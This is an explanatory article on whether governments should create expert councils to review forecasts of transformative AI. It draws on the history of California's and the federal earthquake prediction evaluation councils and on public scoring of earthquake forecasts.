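# Expert councils for reviewing forecasts of transformative AI

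## What forecast review means, for earthquakes and for AI

In forecast review, experts who did not make a forecast examine it, usually so that an official can decide whether to act on it. Seismologists have done this for about half a century. In the United States, a California council and a federal one judge earthquake predictions and advise the state and federal governments. Nobody has set up an equivalent for artificial intelligence, although forecasters now publish dates and probabilities for AI that would remake the economy, and some of those dates are only a few years away. People who follow the subject disagree on whether governments should create such a council, and much of the evidence on how well one might work comes from experience with earthquake predictions.

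### The terms

Many AI forecasters try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists his wording beside three others, all somewhat ambiguous because none specifies how much change would be enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters often use a measurable stand-in, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

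| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more | AI that made the world economy grow ten times as fast would qualify; a program that only beat everyone at chess would not. |
| Timeline | A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, best given as a probability for each date | "10% by 2028, 50% by 2035, 80% by 2060." |
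| Prediction | A claim that a specified event will happen within a stated time, place and size range | "An earthquake of magnitude 7.0 to 7.4 will strike this county in September." |
| Forecast | A probability for a specified event in a stated period | "The chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake in this county this week is 2%." |
| Base rate | How often an event happens when there are no unusual signs | A fault that breaks about once a century has a base rate of roughly 1 in 5,200 for any one week. |
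| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur | Rain falls on about 30 of the 100 days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 30% chance. |
| False alarm | A warning that no event follows | A city empties for a predicted earthquake and the month passes quietly. |
| False reassurance | An official message of safety that an event then contradicts | Officials call a run of tremors harmless, and a damaging earthquake follows within days. |

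An official can turn a forecast into a prediction by picking a threshold and raising an alarm whenever the probability passes it. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), which the Italian government requested after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, describes the errors that result. If a swarm of small tremors multiplies the weekly chance of an earthquake on the fault in the table by 100, a multiple seismologists call the probability gain, the chance rises to 1 in 52. An official who raises the alarm at this level will be wrong about 51 times out of 52, while one who waits for an even chance will never raise it and will miss every earthquake. When probabilities stay low, at least one of these errors is common at any threshold. Experts can check the 1 in 52 estimate, but choosing a threshold means weighing needless evacuations against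 missed earthquakes, which seismology alone cannot settle.

### Why seismologists wanted official review

In the early 1970s a team at Columbia University proposed that seismic waves slow down in the rock beneath a coming earthquake and return to normal speed just before it. The geologist Robert Yeats recounts in LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists* that observers had noted such changes before small earthquakes in New York's Adirondack mountains and in Soviet Central Asia. In 1975 Chinese officials ordered people out of their houses shortly before an earthquake of magnitude 7.3. According to a Chinese article quoted in Time's *Forecast* that September, only those who ignored the order in one commune of 2,000 were harmed.

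In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council published *Predicting Earthquakes*, the work of a panel led by Clarence Allen of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Allen wrote that even the panel's most "anti-prediction" members grew more optimistic as they deliberated. In the closing chapter, *Outlook for the Future*, the panel was unanimous that reliable prediction was achievable. Its members thought that scientists would probably predict a California earthquake of magnitude 5 or more within five years. They knew that the only fully evaluated successes were predictions of small earthquakes, and the introduction notes many failures and false alarms.

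The panel's optimism about its own field was misplaced, even though its members had started with a wide range of views, weighed the evidence, and agreed. The US Geological Survey (USGS) now states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

People also feared that a prediction could do damage whether or not it came true. In 1973 a writer in The Spectator foresaw enormous social, political and financial repercussions. J. Eugene Haas and Dennis Mileti of the University of Colorado tried to find out what those would be. *The Impact of Earthquake Prediction* describes how their team asked seismologists what the first credible predictions would look like, took the answers to news organisations, agencies, businesses and over 200 families, and returned two weeks later for considered replies. They condensed the results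 into a scenario.

In the scenario, the Geological Survey reports unusual data in July 1977. Reporters press seismologists for a number, and the seismologists give a 25% chance of a damaging earthquake in about three years. In August 1978 an official prediction gives a 50% probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in September or October 1980. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (CEPEC), the state's review body, endorses it. The insurance commissioner then stops new earthquake policies, building halts, tax revenue falls and the city cuts services. By the end of August 1980, before any earthquake, about a tenth of families have left for good and another half have left temporarily. These responses were stated intentions, and people may act differently in a real case. Still, the interviews suggested that the source of a prediction matters more than any other feature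 of it, so an official endorsement would itself cause much of the cost. If the earthquake came when predicted, the town would have lost a lot of money but saved many lives; otherwise it would have lost the money for no benefit. A National Research Council committee warned in *A Program of Studies on the Socioeconomic Effects of Earthquake Predictions* (1978) that an inaccurate prediction and a poor response could combine with a real earthquake to cause a greater disaster than the earthquake alone.

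In 1976, James Whitcomb, a Caltech geophysicist, said that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 could strike within a year in an area that included part of Los Angeles. Time's *Earthquake Alert* reported that CEPEC would examine his data within two weeks. Whitcomb called his claim a test of a hypothesis, and a city councilman threatened to sue him and Caltech. The earthquake did not occur within the year, and other scientists who tested the wave-speed theory found only a poor correlation, according to LibreTexts.

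The 1976 panel proposed that an official body quickly review every earthquake prediction. It argued in the National Academies' *Social Implications* chapter that predictions could not be kept secret, that unsound ones were certain to appear, and that responding to any of them would be expensive. A timely rejection would spare the public a needless response and lead people to discount the same source later, while an endorsement would make preparation urgent. The body would be a "filter", in the words of the National Academies recommendation, and would neither censor scientists nor make predictions itself. The panel also asked, in the National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, that every prediction give a magnitude range, an area, a time window and a confidence level, so that others could judge whether it had failed. An earlier Academy panel, under the sociologist Ralph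 Turner, had set out a lasting division of labour in which, as Time reported, scientists would make the prediction and elected officials would issue the warning.

California already had a council when the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) was formed. NEPEC, which advises the director of the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), dates from 1979 according to its USGS proceedings, or 1980 according to the USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* page. By the early 1990s, prediction research no longer had its own line in the USGS budget. "We got burned enough back in the 70s and 80s," Terry Tullis said as NEPEC's chair in Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*. NEPEC was created out of hope for earthquake prediction, and it continued after that hope faded because people keep making predictions whether or not the science can support them.

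### How AI timelines reach the public

The oldest way to make an AI timeline is for one expert to name a date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onward. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

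Surveys pool many such judgements. In 2022 the median AI researcher gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the median was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the median answer was 2116. Forecasting platforms pool estimates from many volunteers. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI, under a definition looser than most, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Other forecasters extrapolate measured trends. For example, METR, an outside evaluator (an organisation that examines AI companies' models without belonging to the companies), estimates how long a software task can be before models fail at it half the time, and forecasters project when that length will reach weeks or months.

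Forecasting models add a mechanism for how transformative AI could arrive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to project when developers would have that much computing available, and reached a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Later analysts assumed faster progress in the same kind of model and got dates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

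Sarma and colleagues found that most of this work came out on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, not in indexed journals, and the AI 2027 scenario appeared on a website in 2025. Critics do respond, sometimes at length, but authors don't have to answer them, and no standard review takes place before a minister reads a model. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to criticize the influential models as rigorously as economists and climate scientists criticize theirs.

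### Four kinds of body, four positions

Several kinds of institution could do part of that work. The seismologist Leila Mizrahi describes two that work on forecasts themselves: official systems that issue earthquake probabilities, and the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which exists to support open, long-running tests.

| Kind of body | Earthquakes | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
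| Reviews other people's forecasts before the outcome | CEPEC, NEPEC | No official body |
| Scores forecasts against outcomes | Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability | Platforms such as Metaculus |
| Issues its own forecasts | Official systems in Italy, New Zealand and the United States | No official body |
| Inspects companies' models or internal evidence | None | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR |

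A reviewer has to judge a forecast before the outcome is known, while a scorer can wait. An agency that both issued and reviewed forecasts would be judging its competitors. Inspectors may have information that forecasters lack, such as how much of a company's research its AI already does, without having any view on when transformative AI will arrive. Mixed forms are also possible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes what is in effect a review council for answers instead of forecasts. It would read AI companies' answers about who holds control and judge whether they hold up, without inspecting models.

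There are four positions on whether AI needs an official body of this sort. The first favours a standing review council, which would judge published forecasts and advise an official who decides what to do. The second favours public scoring, in which forecasters make claims that outsiders can check and their track records show whom to trust. The third favours an official forecasting service that issues and updates the government's own probabilities, modelled on operational earthquake forecasting, in which officials regularly release short-term earthquake probabilities. The fourth opposes any official panel and would leave forecasts to open argument while governments prepare for several timelines at once. These positions can be combined. Sarma and colleagues call for independent validation, which points towards review, and also advise planners to prepare for plausible scenarios before anyone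 agrees on the odds, which is much of the case against a panel.

The positions part on five questions:

- Can experts tell a sound forecast from an unsound one before the event? A review council depends on it, and public scoring does not.
- Will enough AI forecasts come due, and soon enough, for scores to carry information?
- Does an official verdict calm people, or does it lend a weak forecast more weight than it would have had?
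- How much harm does an official body do when it reassures people wrongly?
- Can its members stay independent of the AI companies and still see the evidence the companies hold?

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Large earthquakes and transformative AI are both rare and potentially very damaging. The number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each step up in magnitude, so an active fault system produces roughly 10,000 of magnitude 2 for each one of magnitude 6, according to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. Seismologists therefore get most of their practice on small earthquakes, which matter least. AI forecasters can likewise check their predictions against benchmark scores all the time, but transformative AI hasn't happened yet, and skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over to predicting it. Theory is weak in both fields. Seismologists have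 found no reliable warning sign of large earthquakes, and AI researchers with the same training and data often reach very different timelines. In both fields, a forecast can itself alarm the public and cost money.

AI forecasts differ from earthquake forecasts first in how hard it is to tell whether the predicted event has happened. Nobody disputes whether a magnitude 7 earthquake has happened, but two forecasters could argue for years over which of them had been right about transformative AI, because it could exist inside a company well before it changed the economy. Electricity, for example, reached American factories two to four decades before it produced sector-wide productivity gains.

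Earthquakes also recur. A single fault may go a century or more between large ruptures, but seismologists can pool data from many faults and check their forecast probabilities against what happened. Transformative AI would happen only once, and its two usual precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are too few to give a usable base rate. No one could tell from the outcome whether a single forecast of "10% by 2028" was well calibrated. Reviewers would have to rely on the quality of the argument and on forecasts of smaller milestones along the way.

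The last difference is that AI forecasts can change the timing of what they predict. Towns respond to an earthquake forecast, but their response doesn't affect when the fault breaks. AI developers and their investors read AI forecasts, and a short timeline that many people believe can attract investment and make rivals move faster, which brings the date nearer. It can also frighten a government into restrictions that push the date back. This makes scoring awkward, because a forecaster whose warning led to a slowdown will look mistaken. Some of those who expect human-level AI within one to four years also lead the companies trying to build it, whereas no seismologist who brings a prediction to NEPEC can make the earthquake happen.

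## The case for a standing council that reviews forecasts

When a forecast alarms the public, officials and journalists usually can't judge it themselves and have little time to find someone who can. A standing review council would give them one competent answer quickly. If a government instead waits to appoint experts until the alarm has started, many of the best candidates will already have taken sides in public, and critics will say the choice of members decided the verdict. Appointments also take time, so the answer may arrive after people have decided what to do.

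### How fast a council can answer

On 26 September 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to 4.3 struck near Bombay Beach on California's Salton Sea, in a swarm of more than 150 mostly tiny ones. The swarm was near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault, which last broke there over 300 years ago, and seismologists worried that it could set off a much larger earthquake. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) asked CEPEC for advice, and the members met by teleconference at 8:30 the next morning, according to CEPEC's *The Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm of September 2016* (2016). They used several existing models to estimate a 0.03% to 1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the following week. They advised Cal OES to alert local emergency services and tell residents to stay prepared, and no large earthquake followed.

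Cal OES misreported CEPEC's answer to the public. *Background of the September 2016 Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm* (Beroza, 2026) recounts that the Cal OES notice attached CEPEC's probabilities to the wrong event, another earthquake of magnitude 4.3 or larger. The actual chance of that was about 30%, and a later study that Beroza quotes found that the mistake understated the hazard by a factor of 500. Cal OES corrected it on 30 September, after the Los Angeles Times had reported the error, and by then nearly all of the extra risk had passed. Beroza was on the council at the time and still is. Members complained that Cal OES had named them as the source of figures they hadn't given, although CEPEC reports to Cal OES and not to the public. An AI council would need the right to publish its own findings, or at least to check the official statement before its release.

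Governments have set up their AI bodies much more slowly. Britain announced the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of advanced AI, at a summit in November 2023. The interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, over US objections, according to Minkara (2026). The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Both projects were far larger than a review of one forecast, and a small panel could work faster. In January 2011, NEPEC asked eight experts to reassess the earthquake hazard around New Madrid, Missouri, and it had their report by April, according to the USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)* page. But NEPEC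 already existed and could appoint the experts under its own rules.

Speed matters less for AI than for earthquakes. The extra risk from an earthquake swarm fades within days, whereas AI forecasts usually concern years, so a minister could often wait a month for advice. The stronger argument for a standing council is that its members are chosen early. Officials who choose members before anyone knows which forecast the council will judge can't choose them to reach a particular verdict.

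A council also costs little to run. CEPEC's members are unpaid, and between 1986 and 2016 the council met only 17 times to assess seismic activity, or about once every two years. But a council with so little to do may stop meeting. Goltz (2026), in *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation History of Advisory Plan*, told the members that CEPEC had not always met regularly and that it should. NEPEC was inactive for years until the USGS reconstituted it in 2006.

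### How the earthquake councils work

| | NEPEC | CEPEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it advises | The director of the USGS | The director of Cal OES and the governor |
| Members | A chair, a vice chair and 8 to 12 others. The chair and at least half of the members come from outside the USGS. | Up to nine voting members and one non-voting member |
| Who calls on it | The USGS | The State Geologist or the director of Cal OES |
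| Who decides on a warning | The director of the USGS | The director of Cal OES |

The NEPEC rules in the table come from its charter as it stood in 1993, which *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Frizzell, 1994) summarises. The USGS has since made NEPEC a subcommittee of another advisory body. Under the charter, NEPEC evaluates other scientists' predictions and does not issue predictions from its own data. NEPEC often asks a working group to study a question, and similarly, any council member who joins the group cannot vote when the council evaluates the group's results.

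CEPEC has a wider remit. According to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* page, it meets when an earthquake or volcanic event might be a precursor to a larger one, when scientists have prepared a prediction for California, when new research bears on long-term risk, or when the State Geologist considers another matter important. During an earthquake swarm there may be no forecast to review, so the members estimate the probability of a larger earthquake themselves, as they did in 2016. Their work then overlaps with that of an official forecasting service.

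A prediction normally reaches CEPEC's agenda through a member or an agency, which must send the chair a request with supporting documents at least 14 working days before a regular meeting. The by-laws in CEPEC's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation* (2025) also let individuals raise urgent matters during an open period at every meeting. Anyone who presents a prediction becomes a temporary member until the council has judged it, and has legal immunity for what they say on the record. That immunity could have helped James Whitcomb, whom a Los Angeles councilman threatened to sue in 1976. It would matter for AI too, because an employee who brought a company's unpublished results to a council might otherwise risk a lawsuit.

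CEPEC can send a recommendation to Cal OES only after a vote with a majority of its members present. Members may not speak for the council unless the chair authorises it. In an emergency, the chair can convene a call without the public notice that California's open-meeting law normally requires. The State Geologist describes the event and the area's seismic history, the members agree on a description and a suggested recommendation, and the State Geologist confirms the agreement by email. NEPEC has a similar exemption. In September 2020 the USGS used it to get urgent advice on which models to trust during another swarm near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault.

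Neither council can order anyone to act, but California Code's *Public Resources Code Section 2803* (2025) requires the state to have a response plan for short-term predictions. The plan must include peer review involving CEPEC, a public warning system, and strategies for both false alarms and missed earthquakes. Goltz, who managed the drafting of the 1990 plan, recalls that it set three levels of response, for probabilities of 10% or less, 11% to 49%, and 50% or more. Officials would therefore have argued about how much disruption each probability justified before they faced a particular prediction. An AI council could do little good without a similar plan.

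Nobody has activated that plan. Its drafters expected CEPEC to validate more predictions after the one for Parkfield, a town on the San Andreas Fault where the USGS had built a major experiment around an expected earthquake. The companion plan, for seismic activity that might precede a larger earthquake, has been used many times. Similarly, most of the reports that NEPEC has issued since 2007 concern official forecasting methods. In *NEPEC*, Blanpied and Arrowsmith (2026) list topics from the council's history, which include only "several specific predictions and prediction methods". Governments set up the councils to filter outsiders' predictions, but the councils have spent most of their recent time on other work.

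### Two reviews of one forecaster

Both councils reviewed predictions by the Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok, 16 years apart. His team used computer programs to search earthquake catalogues for patterns, such as unusual clustering or a rise in activity, and declared a "time of increased probability" when enough of them appeared together. By 1988 the team had predicted that an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more would strike California or western Nevada before the end of 1991.

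NEPEC commissioned two independent reviews of the method and invited Keilis-Borok to a hearing in June 1988. The minutes, in *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Updike 1989), show that much of the work was finding out what he was predicting. He reported that the same patterns had come before 19 of 21 strong earthquakes worldwide, and that a strong earthquake had followed 22 of 30 appearances of the patterns. But his team had adjusted the programs to fit those same earthquakes. A second program had matched 9 of 9 earthquakes in southern California, but questioning revealed that the team had fitted the boundary of the area to the data too. If the boundary had run farther north, the program would have raised no alarm.

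Members pressed Keilis-Borok for a probability. He told them that the chance had certainly risen, but that "if you ask for a number you are vulnerable". He would say only that the chance of a major earthquake was above 50% over something less than 30 years. Keiiti Aki pointed out that an official working group had already given southern California a 60% chance over 30 years, so without a number nobody could tell what the new prediction added. Members also couldn't establish which alarms were in force, and no map of the whole area existed. At the end of the day Randall Updike, the council's executive secretary, wrote out the predictions with Keilis-Borok, including their areas, magnitudes and end dates.

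The next morning each member gave an opinion. Wayne Thatcher was sceptical, while Robert Wallace was impressed that the patterns seemed to hold worldwide. Brian Tucker thought the council had been too lenient, because it would have demanded a probability from a less eminent scientist. Thomas McEvilly wanted to ignore an extension that Keilis-Borok had added to the area on the spot, but two colleagues insisted on recording it, in case an earthquake came and people argued over whether he had predicted it. The council agreed that the method deserved more study but was not mature enough to influence public policy.

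No earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more struck the area by the end of 1991. This is weak evidence that the members could tell a good prediction from a bad one. Large earthquakes are rare, so a council that rejected every prediction would nearly always look right. NEPEC did endorse the Parkfield prediction, and that earthquake came more than a decade after the predicted window. The hearing is stronger evidence of the members' judgment. In two days, without knowing whether the earthquake was coming, they turned a vague alarm into dated statements that anyone could check, and found that some of the method's past successes came from fitting.

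Keilis-Borok was at the University of California, Los Angeles, by the time CEPEC took up his work. His team had correctly predicted earthquakes in Japan and central California in 2003. It then predicted that an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more would strike a region of southern California that included the Mojave Desert and the Coachella and Imperial valleys by 5 September 2004. This time the team gave odds, which the Daily Bruin (2004) reported as 50/50, five times the normal probability. *New method predicts earthquake in SoCal* (Lee, 2004) quoted CEPEC's finding that the method "appears to be a legitimate approach in earthquake prediction research". Supporting a line of research is a much weaker claim than saying that an earthquake was likely, but Lee's article opened with the news that the council had "found promise" in the method.

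Other seismologists said that month that such predictions were interesting but unproven. Keilis-Borok told reporters that his group had made other forecasts, which he would not disclose for fear of "disruptive behavior", according to China Daily's *Scientist predicts earthquake by Sept 5* (2004). The deadline passed without the earthquake (Lee, *Predicted California quake never occurs*, 2004).

The miss was weak evidence against the method. If 50% was five times the normal chance of an earthquake, the normal chance was about 10%. There would then be no earthquake half the time if the method worked as claimed and 90% of the time if it was worthless, so the miss favoured the view that it was worthless by only 1.8 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand would still have given the method about a 36% chance of being sound. A hit would have favoured the method by 5 to 1.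 Neither result could have proved CEPEC's verdict right or wrong. It would take many such cases, including forecasts that Keilis-Borok was keeping private, to show how well the council judged.

### Putting an AI forecast to the council's questions

On 1 September 2016, at the request of the USGS, NEPEC approved a statement on how to pose earthquake predictions and test prediction methods, which the USGS published as *Recommendations from NEPEC on evaluating earthquake predictions* (2016). The council's charter had long defined a prediction as a statement of time, location and magnitude that includes an analysis of the uncertainty in each, which is close to what the National Academy panel had asked for in 1976. Seismologists who test predictions also want to know how likely the event was anyway and what would end the prediction early.

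Suppose someone brought an AI council the claim that "a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027".

| Requirement | Does the claim meet it? | A version that would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the event | No. "Superhuman" could mean better than an average researcher or the best one, and at some tasks or all of them. | "Does every part of the job as well as the best researchers at the leading companies, faster and at lower cost" |
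| Place | No. The system might exist only inside a company, or be on sale. | "Inside any AI company, whether or not the public can use it" |
| Time | Yes, though as worded an arrival in December 2026 would make it false. | "By 31 December 2027" |
| Confidence | No. "Will" leaves no room for doubt. | "With a probability of 40%" |
| A way to judge the outcome | No | "As judged by a named outside evaluator, on projects chosen in advance" |
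| Chance of the event anyway | No | "Against 15% from a named survey of researchers" |
| What ends the prediction early | No | "Void if governments halt the training of larger models" |

The claim meets one of the seven requirements. A council could send it back for that reason alone, and the forecaster could fix most of the problems in an afternoon. The hardest to fix is how the outcome would be judged, because an evaluator can judge only the systems that companies let it see.

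Few serious AI forecasters claim certainty, so a good part of an AI council's work might be to report the probabilities that headlines leave out of their forecasts.

Once the claim was well posed, the council could ask the questions it put to Keilis-Borok, beginning with how much the forecast depends on the forecaster's choices. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Suppose a forecaster expects a superhuman researcher soon after AI can complete projects that take a person a month. Going from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to one working month (about 167 hours) takes about 4.4 doublings. That is about 18 months at the faster rate and 31 months at the slower one, so the choice of rate alone moves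 the date by more than a year. Reviewers could find this out from the forecaster's own spreadsheet. They would have much more trouble judging whether month-long software projects are a good sign of research ability, which experts in the field disagree about.

NEPEC's 1988 verdict, that a method deserved study but wasn't ready to guide policy, would also be less useful for AI. Such a verdict does little harm when the event is unlikely in any given year and the method can build a record on other earthquakes. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI, in which officials need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act on. An AI council that waited for forecasting methods to mature could still be waiting when transformative AI arrived. It would have to tell officials how much weight to give an immature method, and the earthquake councils offer less experience to draw on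 for that.

### What the existing AI bodies do about timelines

In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested an institution modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would regularly and independently evaluate, among other things, "estimated timelines for technological milestones". The proposal's seven signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They wanted the panel to stay out of regulation and, at first, only to establish facts. It would have come closer to a review council than anything governments have built since. But a panel that estimates timelines itself is partly a forecasting service, and NEPEC's charter would have barred it from also reviewing other people's estimates.

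When the United Nations was designing its panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would report every six months and could write shorter reports on urgent topics in between. None would have had the job of forecasting timelines or reviewing forecasts, although the chair of the capabilities group could have chosen a prominent forecast as the topic of an urgent report. The proposal also called for every report to include all credible positions on an issue. A government reading such a report would learn the range of expert opinion, but someone would still have to decide which positions were credible. A review council's job is to make that decision openly and give reasons for it.

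The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel documents scientific agreement and disagreement but does not recommend policies. On the pace of progress, the summary of its preliminary report adds little to the doubling trend. The panel writes that if the trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It gives no date or probability, so by NEPEC's standard the statement is not a prediction. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 and will issue thematic briefs as the technology develops. The members could choose to examine a published forecast in one of these briefs.

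The International AI Safety Report is older and has broader official backing. A panel of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advises the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. The report's rules require its writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views when they fail to reach a consensus. In the first full edition, they reported that experts disagreed on whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. This was a fair account of opinion in January 2025, but a minister deciding whether to believe a particular forecast could have found support in it for any of the three answers.

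Scientists in the European Union have a power closer to CEPEC's. Under the AI Act of 2024, a panel of independent experts can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The European Commission can then demand documents from the company and evaluate the model. An alert must concern a particular model, so the experts could not issue one in response to a forecast that a dangerous model will exist in 2027.

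These bodies assess AI itself, and their published tasks do not include questioning a forecast's author and giving officials a verdict on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues examined individual forecasting models in their RAND review, but that was a single study by a research organisation. The EU's alert resembles the part of CEPEC's work that officials have used most, interpreting signs that have already appeared. An AI council whose caseload developed in the same way would spend less time on published scenarios than on events such as a sudden jump in what a new model can do. It would need to see evidence inside the companies to interpret those events.

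## The case for scoring forecasts in public

A review council depends on people trusting its members' judgment, and supporters of public scoring want a system that doesn't. Forecasters would register their probabilities before the event, with no way to change them later, and a rule chosen in advance would score those probabilities against the outcome. Nobody would have to decide whose argument was more convincing, and anyone could check the scores. Vladimir Keilis-Borok, who avoided giving NEPEC a precise probability in 1988, would have had to give one to take part.

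### How seismologists set up their tests

Thomas Jordan, then director of the Southern California Earthquake Center, thought his field had no fair way to judge predictions. In *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick* (2006) he gave four reasons. Journal articles left out details that an outsider would need to check a prediction. Researchers kept adjusting the methods under test. Few had the money or incentive to run a test for years. And they often failed to specify which earthquake data would be used to judge a prediction, which led to disputes over whether it had come true. The councils weren't solving these problems, since NEPEC was dormant and CEPEC had no effective way to test predictions.

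A working group in California, Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), had already begun a remedy by asking research teams to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more over the five years from 2006 to 2010. According to *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010), each team divided the map into cells a tenth of a degree square, roughly 10 kilometres across, and gave an expected number of earthquakes for every cell and magnitude step. The teams agreed beforehand on the area, the period and the earthquake catalogue that would decide the results. They submitted 19 forecasts, including two corrected versions.

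The organisers time-stamped each forecast and tested it only on later earthquakes. One team found errors in its forecasts and sent corrections in November 2006. The organisers kept the faulty versions in the contest and scored the corrected ones only from the day they arrived. By then, two of the earthquakes had happened.

Freezing a forecast in this way guarantees that the test data played no part in building the model. A researcher who tests a model on past earthquakes can promise the same, but may have tried twenty versions and published the one that fitted best. RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), extended the idea to forecasts that change every day. Researchers hand over their programs, and the testing centre runs them on its own computers without the researchers' involvement.

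### From a map of rates to a score

Suppose a model expects λ earthquakes in a cell. If earthquakes occur independently of each other, the Poisson formula gives the probability that exactly n will happen:

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The model's log-likelihood is the sum, over all the cells, of the natural logarithm of this probability. A cell with one earthquake contributes ln λ − λ, and an empty cell contributes −λ. A team therefore scores higher by forecasting high rates where earthquakes strike and low rates elsewhere.

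The score means little until someone compares it with a reference model's score on the same earthquakes. The difference between the two scores, divided by the number of earthquakes, is the information gain per earthquake. Here is a map of four cells on which one earthquake occurs.

| Cell | Rate in the new model | Rate in the reference model | Earthquakes observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |
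| East | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| South | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| West | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | ln 0.70 − 1 = −1.36 | ln 0.25 − 1 = −2.39 | |

The new model gains 1.03, which means it gave the earthquake that happened about 2.8 times the probability that the reference gave it (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). If the earthquake had struck in the east, the new model would have lost 0.92. If earthquakes were equally likely in all four cells, it would lose 0.43 per earthquake on average, so a bold forecast improves the expected score only when the forecaster has reason to favor some cells over others.

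In California, seismologists usually compare new models with a map by Agnès Helmstetter and colleagues, which doesn't change over time and assumes that moderate and large earthquakes will happen near past small ones. For short-term forecasts, seismologists also compare new models with the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others nearby, and larger ones raise it more. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) calls ETAS-type models the strongest established benchmark.

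### What the tests found

Helmstetter's map led the five-year contest at the halfway point, based on only 12 earthquakes, and Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that it was still the best at the end. Other researchers then tried to improve the map by combining it with its rivals into 16 hybrids, which they tuned on the earthquakes of the first contest. Five of the hybrids beat the original map on those same earthquakes by a statistically significant margin. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested the hybrids on 40 new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020, and none significantly beat Helmstetter's map. NEPEC had needed a hearing to catch this kind of fitting to past earthquakes in Keilis-Borok's method. Here new data exposed it without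 a hearing, but only after ten years.

The largest set of results covers next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored 51,625 forecasts that 27 models issued between August 2007 and August 2018. It focused on the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, of which 597 occurred.

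| What a model had to match | Models that did |
| --- | --- |
| Total number of earthquakes, by the Poisson formula | 2 of 21 |
| Total number of earthquakes, by a distribution with more spread | 20 of 21 |
| Locations | 15 of 21 |
| Magnitudes | 20 of 21 |

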